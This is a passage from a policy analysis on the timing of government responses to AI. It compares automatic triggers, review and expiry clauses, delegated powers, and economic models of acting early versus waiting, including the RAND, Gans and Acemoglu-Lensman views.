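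This trigger would have given a false alarm before ChatGPT came out, because the end of the pandemic boom alone lowered the relative position of exposed occupations by about 13 points. The mistake would have been fairly cheap, because jobs were plentiful in 2022 and few young people would have been looking for work for six months. A law that responded by taxing or restricting AI would have done more damage. Congress could also require a second sign, such as rising AI use in the same occupations.

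Employers would have little reason to game the figures if the trigger only gave someone else a training place. If it also raised a tax on firms that use AI, an insurer could reclassify its remaining claims handlers as customer advisers, an occupation with a different exposure rating. Bills that would make employers report layoffs caused by AI have the same weakness, because a manager can usually call a layoff a restructuring. Liu recommends auditable records, outside verification, and regular revision of the thresholds.

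Any Congress can repeal what an earlier one enacted, and it will be most tempted to do so after the trigger has gone off and the payments come due. Thresholds set by executive order are even easier to undo. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A law can also stay in force but lose most of its effect. Bell and colleagues quote a view among scholars that the changes of 1980 "very nearly disabled" Extended Benefits. A trigger in statute still has the advantage that payments start without a new bill, and opponents have to pass one to stop them.

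### RAND's objection to tripwires

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating measures of AI capability as tripwires that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues argue that people find it hard to specify a capability threshold in advance, dispute its significance when AI reaches it, and cannot foresee the circumstances that should shape the response. They would instead use indicators to organise regular assessments.

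Recent events support what they say about disputes. METR had access to confidential evidence, and that still did not settle whether Anthropic had reached its own early warning threshold. Even the milder triggers that Sarma and colleagues recommend for reassessing plans are open to dispute. One is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development and took part in more than 90%, so the company was either well short of the line or far past it, depending on what "substantially automated" means. Another trigger is AI completing software projects that take several weeks, but METR considers its own estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

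The argument from past milestones is weaker. No law attached a consequence to an AI system passing a bar exam, so the lack of a response shows what happens without a trigger. The Extended Benefits law did have a trigger, and in 2020 nearly every state began payments without another vote in Congress. The disputes are also less severe for a figure like the unemployment rate, which an agency has defined and published for decades and the affected firms do not control.

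Sarma and colleagues would let labour policy respond to observed effects, so their objection applies mainly to automatic responses to capability tests. Income support can start automatically, because an unnecessary payment does limited harm and ends when the indicator recovers. An automatic ban on a type of model would be much harder to justify on a disputed test score, but the law could still require a regulator to open an investigation within, say, 30 days of that score.

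### Review dates, expiry clauses and delegated powers

Legislators who cannot agree on a trigger can still set a date to revisit the question. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole law every four years. If a problem arises at a random time, the average wait for a review is half the interval between reviews. With yearly reviews the average wait is 6 months, during which a harm that doubles every 4 months grows almost threefold. With four-yearly reviews it is 24 months, and the same harm grows 64-fold. Changing the law then takes its usual time, so review dates mainly keep problems from being neglected.

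An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This suits a restriction adopted on thin evidence, because its supporters have to defend it again once they know more. It works badly for income support, which people may still need on that date. Congress set the $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits to expire in late July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%, and did not restore any supplement by law until the end of December. A clause linked to the unemployment rate would have continued the payments.

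Delegated powers let officials act without a new law. The Commission, for example, can change the computing threshold this way. The period for objections lasts three to six months, on top of the time needed to prepare the text, while an EU law takes 20 months on average. Unlike a trigger, a delegated power also lets officials consider unforeseen circumstances, which answers part of RAND's objection. But officials have to choose to use the power, and they may hesitate for the same reasons as legislators.

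The power may also be too small for the problem. During the gap in 2020, President Trump used an existing disaster-relief law to pay a smaller unemployment supplement without Congress. That law allowed up to $44 billion in grants, and the payments covered only six weeks of unemployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Legislators who want officials to respond quickly to AI displacement would therefore have to grant them money as well as authority, and decide how much of each before knowing what it will be used for.

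## Should governments act before the indicators move?

Acting early costs money and may prove unnecessary, while waiting is cheap unless the warning comes too late. Suppose that acting now costs c and prevents the harm. A government that waits pays nothing if the harm never comes. If the harm is coming, which has probability p, there are two possibilities. With probability q the signal arrives too late and society suffers the full harm, H. Otherwise the government acts in time and pays c. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

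p[qH + (1 − q)c]

In an invented example, acting now costs 1, the harm would cost 20, and there is a 20% chance that the harm is coming. If the signal has a 10% chance of being late, waiting costs 0.58 on average and is the better choice. If that chance is 50%, waiting costs 2.1 on average, about twice as much as acting now. Waiting and acting now cost the same on average when the chance of a late signal is about 21%.

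Here q is the chance that the timing condition fails, which depends on both how quickly AI spreads and how quickly a government can respond. In the invented example of job losses, a government that needed 30 months to respond had 80, 23 or 13 months of warning, depending on how fast the losses grew. If it thinks the three speeds equally likely, q is two thirds and the loss from waiting is about 2.7. If it could respond within 12 months, it would act in time at all three speeds and q would be zero.

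This calculation assumes that an early law works perfectly and that lawmakers learn nothing by waiting. The table shows how the break-even point changes with those assumptions and with the likelihood of the harm.

| Version of the example | Waiting is cheaper if q is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 21% |
| The chance of harm is 50% | 5% |
| The chance of harm is 5% | 100% |
| An early law has a 30% chance of containing a mistake that costs 3 | 45% |
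| Any law, early or late, prevents only half the harm | 44% |
| An early law prevents half the harm and a later one 90% | 71% |

The last row shows that waiting can be right even when the warning will probably come too late, if a year or two of experience would produce a much better law. If the chance of harm is only 5%, waiting never has a higher expected loss than acting now, because even when the warning is certain to be late, the expected loss from waiting is 5% of 20, or 1.

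### The case for acting early

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) makes no policy recommendations, but some of the facts it describes suggest a high q or a high H. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) after its release, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. If the model proves dangerous, a government that waited for proof cannot undo the release. In 2025 several companies, including Anthropic, added safeguards to new models without proof that they were dangerous, because the harm would be so large if a novice used one to develop a biological weapon.

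In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet restricting it much. They recommend reporting requirements for developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Their main premise is that the capacity to regulate takes a long time to build. They write that if governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

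They reject stricter precaution, partly because uncertainty about the risks makes it hard to know what to restrict. They also reject leaving the matter to the market. AI companies have good reasons to avoid disasters, but competition pushes them to move quickly, and other people would suffer much of the damage from a disaster.

Winter and Bullock go too far when they argue that, because the stakes are so high, nearly anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. Sarma and colleagues at RAND point out that such reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution. If H were a million times c, a two-in-a-million chance of harm would justify acting now whenever the warning was sure to be late. Winter and Bullock avoid the worst of this problem by recommending measures that they expect to cost taxpayers money but barely burden companies, though mandatory testing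 might burden companies more than they expect.

Other advocates want governments to do more than prepare. In an open letter discussed in Fist and Khan's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, AI company employees called on governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI has been slow to affect jobs, but thinks its dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that risks that are speculative or not immediate should not be given low priority for that reason.

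Waiting may not produce a better law either. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, warns that disruption from AI could cause a political backlash and poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Lawmakers would then know more about AI but have less time to think, so the 90% in the table's last row may be too hopeful.

### The case for waiting

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Their main reason is that laws are hard to repeal. Companies reorganise around a new rule and some people come to depend on it for their living, so it survives even if it works badly.

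A large market can also spread a mistake beyond its borders. California once set a flammability rule for furniture fabric that in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers met it with flame-retardant chemicals, some of them potentially toxic, and the harm to health became clear only later. Dickinson and Frazier expect similar trouble from AI laws based on computing power, as ordinary models cross thresholds meant for a few exceptional ones.

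They also warn against requiring audits and disclosures that no agency has the expertise to assess. US environmental impact statements can cost $250,000 to $2 million each, and there is little information on whether they are worth it. Sarma and colleagues add that compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and that badly designed rules could hamper the use of AI for defence. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the products that companies never developed.

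Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. If a chatbot publishes a damaging falsehood or an autonomous machine injures someone, courts can apply existing principles of defamation, negligence and product liability. Lawsuits also uncover facts about what went wrong. Dickinson and Frazier acknowledge that courts are slow, but think slow courts are better than making a mistake permanent. In a later working paper, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, likewise finds that liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many situations.

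This argument works for harms that a victim can prove and a company can pay for. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that old laws can apply to new conduct. But an insurer that lawfully stops hiring junior claims handlers has wronged nobody, so a court has nothing to remedy. Liability also gives too little protection against a catastrophe. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could lose at most a tenth of what its victims lost.

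If legislators do act, Dickinson and Frazier want the law to include an expiry clause and a later review. They also propose "sunrise clauses", which delay a law's start until the agency has the staff and tests to enforce it. A sunrise clause reduces the risk of paperwork that achieves nothing but lengthens the implementation delay, unless the government starts hiring at once.

### Resilience instead of restriction

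Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do a good deal now, though they are often thought to favour waiting because they expect AI to spread slowly. They object to restrictions based on speculative forecasts.

*AI as Normal Technology* rejects the kind of calculation that opens this section, arguing that nobody can estimate p. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. There is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model for AI catastrophes, so estimates vary by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are uncertain too, and a restriction meant to reduce a risk may increase it.

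They also argue that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions are wrong. Resilience meets this test because it means preparing to limit damage whatever its cause. Examples include better defences against hacking, early warning systems, and a stronger safety net for people who lose work to automation.

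A government that rejects probability estimates still has to choose, because doing nothing is a bet that the harm is unlikely or that the warning will come in time. Nor does it need an exact figure. In the opening example, with a 50% chance of a late signal, acting now is cheaper if the probability of harm, p, is above about 10%. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this does not help much when credible estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

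The 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* answers Thompson. It acknowledges that slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse, where its case depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Security researchers have long had automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Those tools were freely available and became an important part of defence.

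The essay calls an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on harms that have not occurred, restricts people other than those who would cause them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Requiring a licence to release AI models would do at least the first two. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that licensing would achieve much, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to control more and more models and research.

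They do not expect a smooth transition. They think earlier government help with security might have reduced the billions of dollars of damage that early internet worms caused before defences improved. Hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended today, so on their view, too, it would be a mistake to wait for reported attacks to rise.

### Two economic models

In a more formal economic analysis, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude that society should adopt a technology such as generative AI slowly at first and faster later.

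In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer the damage permanently. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In their numerical example, people start with a 20% belief that the technology is dangerous, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear. By their formula, that belief falls to about 13% after 10 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

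A sector should switch to the new technology once a year's extra output exceeds the expected loss from switching. That loss depends on the chance that a disaster happens that year, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the lifetime loss if it can't. In one example, if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years.

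In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology can justify slower adoption. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also means that more of the benefits come in the distant future, where a delay of a few years matters less.

The result depends heavily on the damage being large and permanent. In the example, the damage is one to five times a sector's output. When Acemoglu and Lensman make it smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead of slowing it. Permanence matters because the damage grows with the technology, which offsets much of the 4% a year at which they discount the future. If the technology grows at 3.8% a year, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows at the same rate forever has a present value of $500. At 2.6% growth, the present value is $71. A government that expected to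 repair the damage within ten years would have much less reason to delay adoption.

They also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows why this assumption matters. He was responding partly to a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If some harms appear only when people use AI, people learn nothing about those harms during a pause.

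Suppose, with invented figures, that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1 but may do damage of 4. A government that can't learn from early use should allow it only if the probability of damage is below 25%. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and that the government can then stop it. At a 30% probability of damage, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But there is a 70% chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the total expected gain is 0.5. Without discounting, early use is worthwhile if the probability of damage is below 40%.

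The table summarises how the chance to learn changes the best rate of early adoption in Gans's model. A government is "optimistic" if, before learning anything, it expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| How people learn about the harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| By testing it or waiting | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

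A pessimistic government may allow some irreversible use because a limited trial could show that AI is safe enough to adopt widely.

Different AI harms belong in different parts of this table. Delay makes more sense for a model that could help hackers, because developers can test its hacking ability before release and nobody can take back an open-weight model. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, notes that it is hard to learn whether AI will replace claims handlers without letting insurers use it. Insurers can also hire people again, although claims handlers who have left the profession may not come back.

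Gans assumes that any signal of harm arrives before the government's next decision, but employment data often take longer. If the share of US firms using AI kept doubling about every 17 months, and good evidence of harm took 34 months, four times as many firms would be using AI by the time the evidence arrived. Learning from use therefore requires someone to measure the effects quickly, and the case for rapid adoption is weaker in a country where statistics arrive slowly.

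Acemoglu and Lensman think firms will adopt AI too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this, but setting them would require detailed knowledge of the damage in each sector. A simpler policy would let firms in less dangerous sectors use AI freely and make the most dangerous sectors wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman say their results support the EU's approach of regulating "high-risk" uses more strictly. Narayanan and Kapoor object that tasks within a sector can differ more than the sectors do. For example, an insurer may use AI to read scanned forms or to refuse claims, but only a refusal could cause someone to lose their house.

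### RAND's middle position

Sarma and colleagues propose that security policy respond to AI's capabilities and labour policy to its observed effects, with systems for helping workers set up beforehand. They say security policy should assume that dangerous capabilities will arrive at the early end of the plausible range, and that investment in research and skilled staff should continue regardless of how fast people expect AI to advance.

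This approach fits the economic models fairly well. It calls for early action where mistakes are hard to reverse, and for observation where effects appear only in use. But its treatment of labour depends on disruption unfolding over years, so a sudden wave of job losses would be the obvious test.

Suppose the 30-month response in the job-loss example includes 10 months to decide and 20 to implement. Suppose also that having a payment system ready cuts implementation to 2 months. An automatic trigger would also remove the decision delay. The last column shows an extreme case in which many firms hand work to AI agents at almost the same time and job losses double every month.

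| Preparation | Response time | 7-month doubling (23 months' warning) | 4-month doubling (13 months) | 1-month doubling (3 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Payment system | 12 months | In time | Just in time | Too late |
| Payment system and trigger | 2 months | In time | In time | Just in time |

RAND's approach therefore works for income support even when jobs are lost quite fast, but only if governments build the payment systems beforehand. In the extreme case it also needs a trigger. Money would probably not be the main obstacle at first. In the example, losses become hard to manage at 5% of jobs, which is about 8 million in the US. Paying that many people $400 a week would cost roughly $170 billion a year, much less than Congress approved in March 2020.

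Retraining does much worse on this test. A good computer system lets an agency send ten times as many payments, but finding ten times as many teachers would take longer than two months. People also need to know which jobs will still exist when they finish training. If displacement is sudden, a government that waits for observed effects can keep people solvent but probably cannot help most of them into new careers.

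The security half of RAND's position also has a timing problem. A capability test gives warning before an attack, but if freely available models catch up within a few months, governments have only those months to act. Even the EU's ban on nudification apps, which was unusually fast, took 11 months. Officials therefore need the power to test models and respond before a dangerous capability appears. A labour ministry needs different evidence but much the same preparation, such as having its payment system ready before layoffs.

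### Measures both sides could accept

People with very different expectations already agree on some of this preparation. In 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. The writers agree that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. They also want governments to have enough technical expertise to follow the industry, and they oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

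They also agree that a rapid gain in capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a gain is unlikely, but disclosure would help them too, because it could show whether they are right.

Narayanan and Kapoor support safety nets and defences against attack, and so does RAND. All the measures in the table would be useful even if AI changed society slowly.

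| Measure | If AI changes society quickly | If it changes society slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government | Officials can judge a new danger within weeks | They can choose and check the AI that the state buys |
| Disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection | Outsiders learn of dangerous capabilities earlier | Ordinary safety failures are easier to find |
| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Fewer AI-assisted attacks succeed | Fewer ordinary attacks succeed |
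| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | An attacker with AI's help still lacks materials | So does one without it |
| Faster unemployment payments | Help arrives before savings run out | It also arrives sooner in a recession |

The opening calculation shows why preparation can appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Suppose preparation carries a loss of 0.1 and reduces the chance of a late response from 50% to 10%. If the chance of harm is 20%, the expected total loss is 0.68 for preparing and then waiting, 1 for acting now, and 2.1 for waiting unprepared. With these figures, preparing has the lowest expected loss for any chance of harm between about 1% and 31%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that estimates of this chance vary widely is therefore much weaker against preparation than against restrictions.

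Dickinson and Frazier might still object to disclosure rules that produce reports nobody can assess. A government could answer much of that objection by hiring experts first and requiring reports only once those experts are ready. Gans regards mitigation spending as a form of insurance that also reduces how much a government needs to learn before it can safely allow adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the US federal government has done little even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They suspect that resilience is neglected because it requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide money, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. They expect that governments that neglect resilience will be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. People who dislike restrictions therefore have a strong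 reason to support early preparation.

The disagreement over releasing dangerous models is the hardest to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Both sides might therefore accept a short, fixed delay during which hospitals and software companies could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Such a delay would help less with a model that made it easier to create a pathogen, because a few months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Those who fear such a model most would want to keep it from the public indefinitely, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any government could do so for long.
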